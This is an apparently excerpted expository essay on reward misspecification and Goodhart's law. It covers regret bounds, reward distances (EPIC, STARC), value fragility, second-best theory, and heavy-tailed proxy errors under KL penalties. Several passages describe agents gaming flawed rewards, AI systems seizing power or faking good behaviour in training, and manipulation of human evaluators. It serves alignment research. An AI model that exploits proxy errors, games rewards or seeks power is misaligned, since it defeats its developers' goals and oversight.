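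A low average error ensures low regret if the data cover every outcome and the average is low enough. The error on an outcome that makes up a share p of the data can't exceed the average error divided by p, so a low enough average error also makes the uniform error low, and the 2ε guarantee applies. But an average that low may be unachievable. With a million equally common outcomes, the average error would have to be below 0.00000001 to ensure a uniform error below 0.01, and a language model has far more than a million possible answers.

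Fluri and colleagues proved a result of this kind for decisions over time in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If every action in every situation has some probability of appearing in the data, a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of expected error, some realistic data distributions still permit high regret. They found similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy close to the base policy.

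### Distances between reward functions

Uniform error is also a crude way to compare two specifications, because it counts differences that don't affect any decision. Doubling every reward can produce a large error, yet it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If all rewards are tiny, flipping their signs produces only a small error but reverses the ranking.

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change. A developer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), such as a measure of progress, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The agent gains a bonus when it makes progress and loses it when it moves backward. Over a long run these additions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting situation, which the agent can't influence.

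*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance between rewards, called EPIC, that neither kind of harmless change affects. EPIC first removes any shaping from the two rewards, then computes the correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of transitions. A transition is a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

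Comparing rewards directly can reveal errors that watching a trained agent would miss. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A and passes every test. If A later becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

EPIC comes with a limit on regret, but the limit can be very loose. It is

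16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K measures how well the chosen distribution covers what the optimized agents do. It is large if they often make transitions that are rare in the distribution. For a uniform distribution over a tiny world of 32 situations and 4 actions, K could be as high as 4,096. With γ = 0.99, the limit would then be over six million times the distance, multiplied by the size of the reward.

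Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC compares regret with the size of the numbers in the reward function. Those numbers can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same total, so a loss that looks small beside them may be most of what the agent could have gained or lost. Skalse and colleagues instead divide regret by the difference between the best and worst totals that any policy can achieve.

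Skalse and colleagues' own distances, called STARC metrics, also ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible results without changing the action's average reward. Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that scores at least as well on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that the true value it loses, as a share of the achievable range, is at most a constant times the distance. They also proved that some such switch loses at least another constant times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

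These theorems assume finitely many situations and actions, and an agent that can reach every situation. The distance also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so a developer has to know those responses or be able to sample them. The hardest requirement to meet is knowing the true reward, which is needed to calculate the proxy's distance from it. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

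In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. The results were less precise in a continuous environment where a simulated arm reaches for a target. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The distance should have been 0, but they estimated it as 0.90 on a scale that runs to 2. Their estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, so the estimates ranked the rewards correctly but couldn't have been used to certify that any of them was safe. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts the distance between almost all pairs of rewards close to 0.5 on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, which makes random rewards a useful reference point.

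### A small reward for getting halfway

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which it matters a great deal what an error is compared with. An agent moves among a common state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. When the agent tries to leave the common state, it succeeds with only a small probability p at each step. From the intermediate state, it can go straight to the goal or stay. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

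Let M be 100 and p be 0.01. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to complete the cycle and earns 99 in total, or 0.97 per step. This is the best possible policy. The worst is to stop at the intermediate state and earn −1 at every step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, perhaps because its designer wanted to encourage progress.

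| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stop at the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

An agent that optimizes the proxy stops halfway and gets the worst possible result, even though the proxy's error is only 2 and the largest reward is 100.

This is consistent with the 2ε guarantee, which allows a loss of up to 4 per step when ε = 2. The agent loses 1.97, but that is also the difference between the best and worst policies, so even the worst policy satisfies the guarantee. The goal's reward of 100 comes only once in about 102 steps, whereas an agent that stops halfway collects the error at every step. The error is 2% of the largest reward but slightly more than the whole range of average rewards the agent can achieve.

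To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 per step in this world, a developer would need a uniform error of 0.05 or less, which is 1/2000 of the largest reward. The actual loss jumps at a threshold. If the proxy overrates the intermediate state by less than about 1.99, the agent still chooses the best policy and loses nothing. Above that, it chooses the worst policy.

Marklund and colleagues proved a more general result about proxies that mix a state's true reward with its promise, meaning the future reward that a good agent could expect from there. However small the share of promise, there are three-state worlds of this kind in which optimizing the proxy gives the worst possible result. A share of 10% is enough if M is above 900 and p is below about 0.03. Although 10% is a small proportion, it can add a large reward at every step, because the intermediate state's promise exceeds the common state's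 by nearly M when p is very small.

Reward models can acquire this fault from people's ordinary judgements. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method assumes that people judge only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single moves in this way, the method can learn how promising each state is instead of its reward, even with unlimited data. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely.

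Their theorems cover only the three-state world, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can seldom revisit high-reward states and can easily stay in a promising state with low reward. Potential shaping avoids the problem because it rewards changes in progress, so an agent that stays halfway gains nothing by waiting. Rewarding movement toward a goal can still go wrong if the agent doesn't lose that reward when it moves away. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues describe, an agent earned rewards for steering a bicycle closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal without arriving.

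## Can a specification resemble the right values and still lose most of what matters?

A specification with a small uniform error is safe to optimize, but developers rarely know the uniform error. They can more easily check whether the specification contains the right things. But according to Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, two things can be close in their features without being close in desirability. A set of principles that covers honesty, kindness, freedom and most of the other things its writers care about may still be far less desirable than a complete set, even if a reviewer might call it 90% complete. *Complexity of value*, a reference article on a forum for AI safety research, gives the example of a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to their friend.

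### The theorem of the second best

Hammerton and Patra adapt an example from the philosopher David Estlund. A doctor prescribes pill A for a critical heart condition and pill B for pill A's debilitating side effects. If pill B is out of stock, taking pill A alone is closer to the prescription than taking nothing, but may be worse.

Suppose the patient's benefit is 8a − a² − 3(a − b)², where a and b are the doses of the two pills. The last term is the harm from giving doses that don't match. The ideal is a dose of 4 for each pill, which gives a benefit of 16.

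| Dose of B available | Benefit if A stays at 4 | Best dose of A | Benefit at that dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 13 |
| 0 | −32 | 1 | 4 |

Without pill B, the ideal dose of pill A is far worse than no treatment, which is worth 0. When one part of the ideal is lost, it is best to change the other part too.

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind, the theorem of the second best. Economists already knew that perfectly competitive markets produce an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. But if one market can't be competitive, making all the others as competitive as possible may not produce the best achievable outcome, as Wiens (2019) explains in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*. In the ideal economy, the rate at which consumers would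 swap any two goods equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents this equality for one pair of goods, the best achievable outcome usually violates it for other pairs too.

The theorem doesn't apply if the goal and the constraints are separable, which means that each is a sum of parts and each part depends on only one variable. The pill formula isn't separable, because its last term depends on both doses. Hammerton and Patra also complain that some philosophers have taken the theorem to show that the second-best option can't resemble the ideal, when it shows only that the two need not resemble each other.

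Wiens argues that the theorem is about maximizing anything, so it can apply to the balance between values as well as to policies and institutions. Many philosophers have assumed it covers only the latter. In Wiens's model, a society's value is freedom × equality × security, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and having more of one requires giving up some of the others. In the ideal society, freedom is about 0.67 and the other two are about 0.76. This society follows one rule for balancing freedom against security and another for balancing freedom against equality. If something forces a society to have twice as much freedom relative to security as the first rule allows, the best available society also breaks the second rule. This example is weaker than the theorem, because both rules reduce to the same equation, so a society that breaks one has to break the other.

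Wiens also shows that many obstacles don't cause this problem. If equality can't rise above 0.6, the best response is to raise security to 0.96 and leave freedom alone, as most people would expect. The theorem applies when something fixes the ratio between two values at the wrong level. By analogy, if a specification contains several wrong trade-offs that partly offset one another, correcting only one could make the specification worse.

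### When resemblance is a good guide

Estlund calls the general mistake the fallacy of approximation. People commit it when they infer that, because satisfying a whole set of conditions is valuable, satisfying more of them is always better than satisfying fewer. Hammerton and Patra find this definition too narrow, because many conditions come in degrees. They also object that it makes all reasoning by approximation look fallacious.

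Such reasoning can fail when the parts interact, as the two pills do. If the doctor had prescribed a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, either one would help without the other. The reasoning can also fail because of discontinuity, where a small change in a condition causes a jump in value. Suppose an adviser recommends paying $1,000 into a retirement fund to get a government top-up, but the saver has only $900. If the government matches every dollar up to $1,000, paying in $900 is the best choice available. If it pays a bonus only to people who contribute at least $1,000, the saver gets no bonus and would do better to keep the money.

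Hammerton and Patra describe sound approximation as a way to estimate an unknown value. People identify the properties that matter, rank their options by those properties, and infer that the ranking by value is probably similar. Weight ranks plain gold coins from one foundry exactly by market value. It ranks gold jewellery well but imperfectly, because craftsmanship matters too. Weight is nearly useless for comparing a new coin, an 1837 sovereign and a bangle that once belonged to Princess Diana. The method tends to work when each property adds value by itself and the properties don't interact.

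People who write value specifications have to rely on resemblance to some extent because they don't know the value function. If they did, they could skip this procedure and calculate the answer.

The examples in which resemblance misleads usually describe outcomes by things that people want for some further reason, such as pills. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz instead describes outcomes by basic goods, which are valuable for their own sake. If each basic good contributes to total value separately, and more of it is always better, then the achievable outcome closest to the ideal is plausibly the best achievable one. The second condition is necessary because, without it, the ideal level of a good could be 7, and if only levels below 6 were possible, the best of those might be 2.

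People also have two practical ways to deal with the fallacy. They can treat things that interact as a single unit, as when a doctor prescribes both pills or neither, or a government plans education, health and employment together. They can also approach an ideal through small reforms and change course when one goes badly. But the first remedy requires them to know which things interact, and the second works only if they notice mistakes while they can still reverse them. If a powerful AI system made large changes quickly, people might not catch the mistakes in time.

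### Adding and multiplying

The answer depends largely on whether Schwarz is right that basic goods contribute separately. Suppose true value has ten equally important components, and an AI system achieves each to some degree between 0 and 100%.

| Outcome | Total if the components add | Total if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| Nine at 100%, one missing | 90% | 0% |

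If ten components multiply, each has to reach about 99% to keep 90% of the total. More components make this harder. With a hundred components at 90% each, the product is less than 0.003%, while the average is still 90%.

Multiplying the components is plausible when they depend on one another. Freedom may be worth little to someone in constant agony, and happiness may be worth less if it rests on a delusion. But few people think every value works this way. A world without music would be poorer, but most of us would still think it worth living in.

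If value is the sum of ten components, each contributing at most a tenth of the total, a specification that omits one can lose at most 10%, however hard a system optimizes it, because the system gets the highest possible score on the other nine. This assumes that the omitted component can't do worse than contribute nothing. If it can become harmful, the loss may be much larger.

### What happens to the values that a proxy leaves out

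*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which a robot keeps changing the world to raise a proxy for what people value. The world has several attributes, and people prefer more of each, but limited resources make it impossible to increase them all indefinitely. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path, on which revenue always equals engagement and diversity always equals well-being.

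| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is useful, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to improve. Past the midpoint, each further gain is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it.

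Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the robot wouldn't have settled.

This proof assumes that every attribute uses some of the same limited resources, that the proxy always rewards more of the attributes it includes, and that the robot keeps optimizing until no improvement remains. The robot would gain nothing by reducing an omitted attribute that used no shared resources, and it would preserve one that it needed to raise its score.

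An omitted attribute may not matter much, even at its minimum. The recommendation system reduces two of its four attributes to zero and still achieves 71% of the best possible value. The loss is much larger if omitted attributes can keep getting worse. Suppose two attributes can add up to at most 10, each contributes 1 − e^(−s) to true value at level s, and the proxy counts only the first.

| First attribute | Second attribute | Proxy score | True value |
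|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.99995 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −3 | 0.999998 | −18 |
| 15 | −5 | 0.9999997 | −146 |

True value is additive here, but the robot causes enormous harm to gain less than 0.01 on the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two general conditions for this kind of result. The first is that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, a robot that fully optimizes an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out.

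The model also suggests two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the other attributes correctly in that situation, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. But it is hard to make a robot preserve many things that nobody has written down. People can also revise the proxy as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes that currently give the most value for the resources they use. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to include until all four reach 5. Revision works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and lets them change its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies can reach the best possible outcome, at least in the model.

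### Is human value fragile?

Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future lacking just one important part of it could be almost worthless. If an AI preserved every human value except the desire for novelty, it might create a future in which people repeat a single optimal experience forever. Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission would be this serious, but not that every omission would be.

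In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) make a similar argument about civilization as a whole. They measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction is worth 0, and the best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go, is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5.

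They then imagine a world of a hundred billion happy and free people, with no war, a restored natural environment and very little suffering. They argue that even this world might have a flaw that removes most of its potential value. For example, people might own vast numbers of conscious digital minds, or they might be wrong about what makes a life go well. If friendship and autonomy matter for their own sake, a civilization of blissful machines that lacked both could be nearly worthless. If only conscious experience matters, a civilization devoted to friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

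Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, which would explain how one flaw could do so much damage. Their simplest model has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

The result depends heavily on how the factors combine and whether they vary independently. The first and third rows below change these assumptions while keeping the five factors.

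| How the five factors combine | Average future | Future at the 99.9th percentile | Share of futures at least half as good as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Multiplied, all rising and falling together | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |

A society wise enough to get one factor right may well get others right, so independence is a pessimistic assumption. The result also depends on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on an online forum, suggests that with hundreds of factors the average future might have around 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and it isn't clear whether physical and mental health, for example, should count as one factor or two. The model is weak evidence that value is fragile, though it does explain how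 it could be.

Moorhouse and MacAskill make another argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication. They call a moral view "fussy" if it counts few futures as mostly great, and "easygoing" if it counts many. The view that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well is fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a civilization that filled only the Milky Way with flourishing lives would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. A mostly great future would also require finding the best uses of resources, which may be far better than typical good ones.

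If value has an upper limit, the size of a future matters less, but small flaws could matter more. Suppose the good and bad parts of a future each have their own limit, and a single utopian solar system is enough to get halfway to the limit for good. If one star system in 10^22 were as bad as that one was good, it would cancel half of the achievable value. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such a view may be easygoing, but they find it implausible because it implies that if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding one utopian solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

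### A missed opportunity and a catastrophe

The Milky Way example also shows that a future can lose most of its possible value without being a catastrophe, because a galaxy of flourishing people would still be far better than anything that has happened so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many futures that fall short on their scale would be wonderful in absolute terms.

Regret can therefore be large even when nobody is harmed. If a doctor never prescribes more than dose 1 of the drug from the first section, the patient misses most of the available benefit but is not harmed. At dose 40, the patient would have been much better off without the drug.

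The two arguments about incomplete values support different worries. If true value is a product of factors between 0 and 1, a missing factor can reduce it to zero but never below. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an omitted attribute can become so bad that the world would have been better off without the robot. A developer who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe could accept a specification that misses much of what is valuable, as long as the system doesn't damage what people already have.

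An AI system that took control of the world to pursue a flawed goal could destroy what people have now and prevent them from building a better future. Whether it would try to take control depends on what it is willing to do as well as on how closely its goal matches theirs.

### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Some critics of the fragility argument doubt that machines will get human values wrong in such a damaging way. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has compared values to faces. A face is also complicated, and leaving out the nose would ruin it, yet image generators learned to produce convincing faces from examples.

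The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an image classifier can recognize cats reliably in new photographs even if it does so in a strange way, and even if someone could construct an image that fools it but not a person. It probably needs a more accurate concept of a cat to create the most catlike image possible, because then it is optimizing the concept directly. The same distinction limits what Grace's example can show, since generating a typical face is a different task from searching for the image that scores highest as a face.

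Carlsmith's essay is a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs built with current methods will have alien motives and that superintelligent ones would therefore destroy humanity. Carlsmith grants that if an AI has long-term goals that are even slightly wrong and optimizes them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. But developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely and refuses to seize power, which Carlsmith thinks leaves more room for error.

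Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another cares about a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", that matches honesty in every training case but differs in some unusual ones. If honesty keeps the first AI from deceiving people to gain power, schmonesty may do the same for the second, because it only has to rule out the dangerous actions that the AI has a chance to take. An AI can also use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and then choosing among the rest on other grounds, so it never has to search for the most honest action.

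Carlsmith argues that even an AI with exactly correct long-term goals might take over the world, because it could achieve them better with more power. The future might then be good, but people would have lost control of it.

Carlsmith therefore separates the fragility of value from what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. If corrigibility were fragile, a small difference in an AI's decision rules, invisible in training, would probably lead to a catastrophic attempt to gain power later. Carlsmith knows of arguments that value is fragile, though he finds them underdeveloped, but he knows of no similar arguments about corrigibility. He also notes that the usual arguments for value fragility would apply to small differences between people, which implies that one person's values, optimized hard enough, would be disastrous by another's standards. That could be a reason to doubt the arguments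 or to worry about people too.

Yudkowsky now puts less emphasis on the old fragility thesis. In a comment Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book says little about it because current technology is unlikely to come so close to human values. He expects an AI to learn goals that look roughly right in training, but whose highest-scoring outcomes elsewhere are very different from what its developers hoped for.

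Carlsmith's proposal has its own difficulties. A system that mustn't lie may look for a harmful way to achieve its goal without lying. If developers give the rule too little weight, the system will break it when the reward is large enough, and if they give it too much, the system may become too cautious to be useful. A system might also behave well in training only because it expects to gain power later. Carlsmith thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, even though it might work.

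## Why does strong optimization find the places where a specification is wrong?

An outcome can get a high score because it is good or because the specification overrates it. Selecting for high scores favours both kinds of outcome, so the top-scoring outcome in a large search tends to be overrated even when the specification's errors are random and average zero. The damage depends mainly on how common very large errors are and on whether those errors are related to true value.

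### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose a system uses best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, and each answer's proxy score is its true value plus an error. Value and error are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and about 68% of draws between −1 and 1.

*Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for the average size of the largest of n draws from this curve. For n = 1,000, the result is 3.24. The sum of two independent draws is √2 times as spread out as a single draw, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average about 2.3 of the winning score is true value and 2.3 is error.

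The search still helped, because an answer picked at random is worth 0 on average. But the answer with the highest true value among the 1,000 was worth 3.24 on average, so the regret is about 0.95. More generally, the share of the top score that reflects true value is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If the standard deviation of the errors were twice that of the true values, this share would be only a fifth.

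A heavy-tailed error with probability density 2/(π(1 + x²)²) has the same average and standard deviation as the previous error, so the correlation between the proxy and true value is still 0.71. But an error above 5 occurs about once in 600 answers, instead of once in 3.5 million. The table gives average results for both kinds of error.

| Answers sampled | True value of the best answer | True value of the winner, bell-curve error | True value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
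|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.06 |

With heavy-tailed errors and 1,000 answers, the winning score averages 8.3, and only about 8% of it is true value. With a million answers, the winning score averages about 81, but almost all of it is error, and the result is worse than with 1,000.

A score of 6 can come from a value of 3 and an error of 3, or from a value of 0 and an error of 6. If value and error both follow bell curves, the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second, because each further unit of value or error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last. With the heavy-tailed error, the second is more than six times as likely as the first.

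The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* places the boundary between these two patterns at c = 1 when the chance of exceeding x falls roughly as e^(−x^c) for both value and error. If c is above 1, as it is for a bell curve, the most likely high scores combine some value with some error. If c is below 1, they consist almost entirely of one or the other, and nearly always of error if the error has the heavier tail.

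### Regressional and extremal failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "regressional failure" for this selection for error and describes it as unavoidable, since any inexact proxy includes some error. "Extremal failure" occurs when selection reaches conditions so unusual that the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional failure with a team that drafts basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be good, but not the best, because height is only part of skill. The tallest man on record illustrates extremal failure. He was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Height helps ordinary people at basketball, but that relationship stops holding well before 2.72 metres.

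*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to correct, because Bayes' rule can adjust a score for its likely error. If the errors in the example above follow a bell curve, the adjustment halves every score, which corrects the expected overestimate but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the ranking changes. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected true value of about 1.5, compared with only about 0.4 for one that scores 10, so the lower-scoring answer is the better choice. But this correction requires knowing how the errors are distributed, including the very large ones that ordinary samples seldom contain.

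Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can happen. The proxy may leave out terms too small to notice in familiar cases, as the crude drug specification leaves out side effects. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change at some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Someone who suspects a missing term can sometimes estimate it from careful measurements at low doses, but measurements in light wind won't reveal how the gauge behaves beyond its design speed.

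Manheim and Garrabrant also describe causal failure, where acting on a proxy changes its relationship to the goal, and adversarial failure, where another agent exploits the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure. If informative answers happen to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selection will then produce longer answers that are no better.

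### Why a KL penalty can fail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy can limit such failures. They modeled the proxy as true value plus error, as above, and found that the answer depends on how heavy the error's tails are.

If value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy under the penalty rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty. If value and error both follow bell curves and the penalty has strength β, the best policy has an average true value and an average error of 1/β each, at a KL divergence of 1/β². A β of 0.25 gives a true value of 4 at a KL divergence of 16. Half of the proxy score is still error, but more optimization always increases true value.

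However, if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an enormous average score and almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this with a policy that behaves like the base policy, except that it produces answers scoring above a very high level t slightly more often, with probability c/t for a constant c. These answers add at least about c to the average score. As t grows, they become so rare that the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

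With the heavy-tailed error from the table, a score above one million has a chance of about 2 in 10¹⁹ under the base policy. A policy that raises this chance to 1 in 100,000 increases its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.0003. With bell-curve errors, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 56. The extra high scores come from error, so average true value hardly changes. A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because for any β there are answers so rare and overrated that making them more likely raises the average score by more than the penalty.

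The theorem shows that such policies exist, but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which might also increase true value. They are more worried about systems that adjust the penalty to hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a policy starts exploiting errors, it can raise its score by making each exploit more extreme, and it may give up good answers to stay at that target.

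A developer can rule out this failure by capping the reward, but the cap can distort the objective. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose profits are naturally heavy-tailed. If its reward stops counting gains and losses beyond some size, the program has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for these results. When errors are independent of value, extreme selection returns true value to the base policy's level but no lower. A reader of the forum post objected to the word because the system only ends up where it started. The author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while learning another, and wasn't meant to suggest a global catastrophe.

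### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The distributions of the Pythia model's scores and of Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts looked roughly like bell curves. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify because of an outlier.

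Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also used a search method to find strings that Starling scores too highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary texts, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and would raise its average score by only about 0.02. So the search didn't find the kind of error the theorem requires, which is one so large that a policy could exploit it with little KL divergence.

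This is mildly reassuring evidence about two small models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The tests also measured the score's tail, not the error's, although if the score is light-tailed, the error probably is too.

The result also doesn't explain why quality fell in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* when small reward models were optimized too hard. This shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors weren't independent.

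### When errors depend on true value

Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much it matters whether error is independent of true value. True value follows a standard bell curve. If an answer's true value is between −1 and 1, its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Otherwise, the proxy is exactly right. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value.

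An answer can score above 8 either because its true value is above 8 or because its value is ordinary and the error is at least 7. The first has a chance of less than one in a million billion and the second is far more likely, so almost every very high score belongs to an ordinary answer. Answers that score above 8 have an average true value of about 0.5. The average would have been 1.7 if the proxy had made equally large errors about all answers.

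Kwa and colleagues say that true value approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, because among the ordinary answers, those with higher true values need slightly less error to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since true value would have risen without limit if the errors had been independent. Removing the errors from the best answers made selection worse, because those answers could no longer benefit from being overrated.

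One reader of the forum post thought it implausible that error and value are independent in the failures that matter most. For example, an expert can usually judge whether an AI safety proposal is good, but that judgement may become worthless if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The error then won't resemble random noise unrelated to the proposal's quality. One author agreed in a reply that extremal failure is probably more important overall, but said the post was meant to show that bad outcomes are possible even when error and value are independent.

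### Useless and harmful optimization

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. The form depends on the correlation between proxy score and true value among the answers with the highest proxy scores. The law is weak if that correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative.

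As an example of the weak form, suppose true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is on the boundary between light and heavy. If the average error is 0.1, the average true value of the selected answers rises to about 0.90 and stays there however hard the system selects.

Now suppose the error follows a power law, with a density proportional to 1/x⁴. Errors above a large threshold then average 1.5 times that threshold. Among answers that score above 11, a perfect answer with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 10, so its error averages 15 and its score averages 16. A worthless answer needs an error of at least 11, so its score averages 16.5. Among these answers, the worst now tend to have the highest scores. As selection gets stronger, average true value first rises, then falls back to 0.5, its value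 without selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from cases like this one. If the proxy and true value have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Under this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to keep as few as the top 14%, but keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is far too strict when errors follow a bell curve, because stronger selection then always helps. It also fails when true value has a heavier tail than the error, because the highest scores then belong to outcomes whose true value is exceptionally high.

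They also construct a case in which optimization does unlimited harm. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors. Strong selection favours the outcomes with the heaviest-tailed errors, so true value falls without limit. Checking the errors' average and variance at each level of true value would not reveal the problem.

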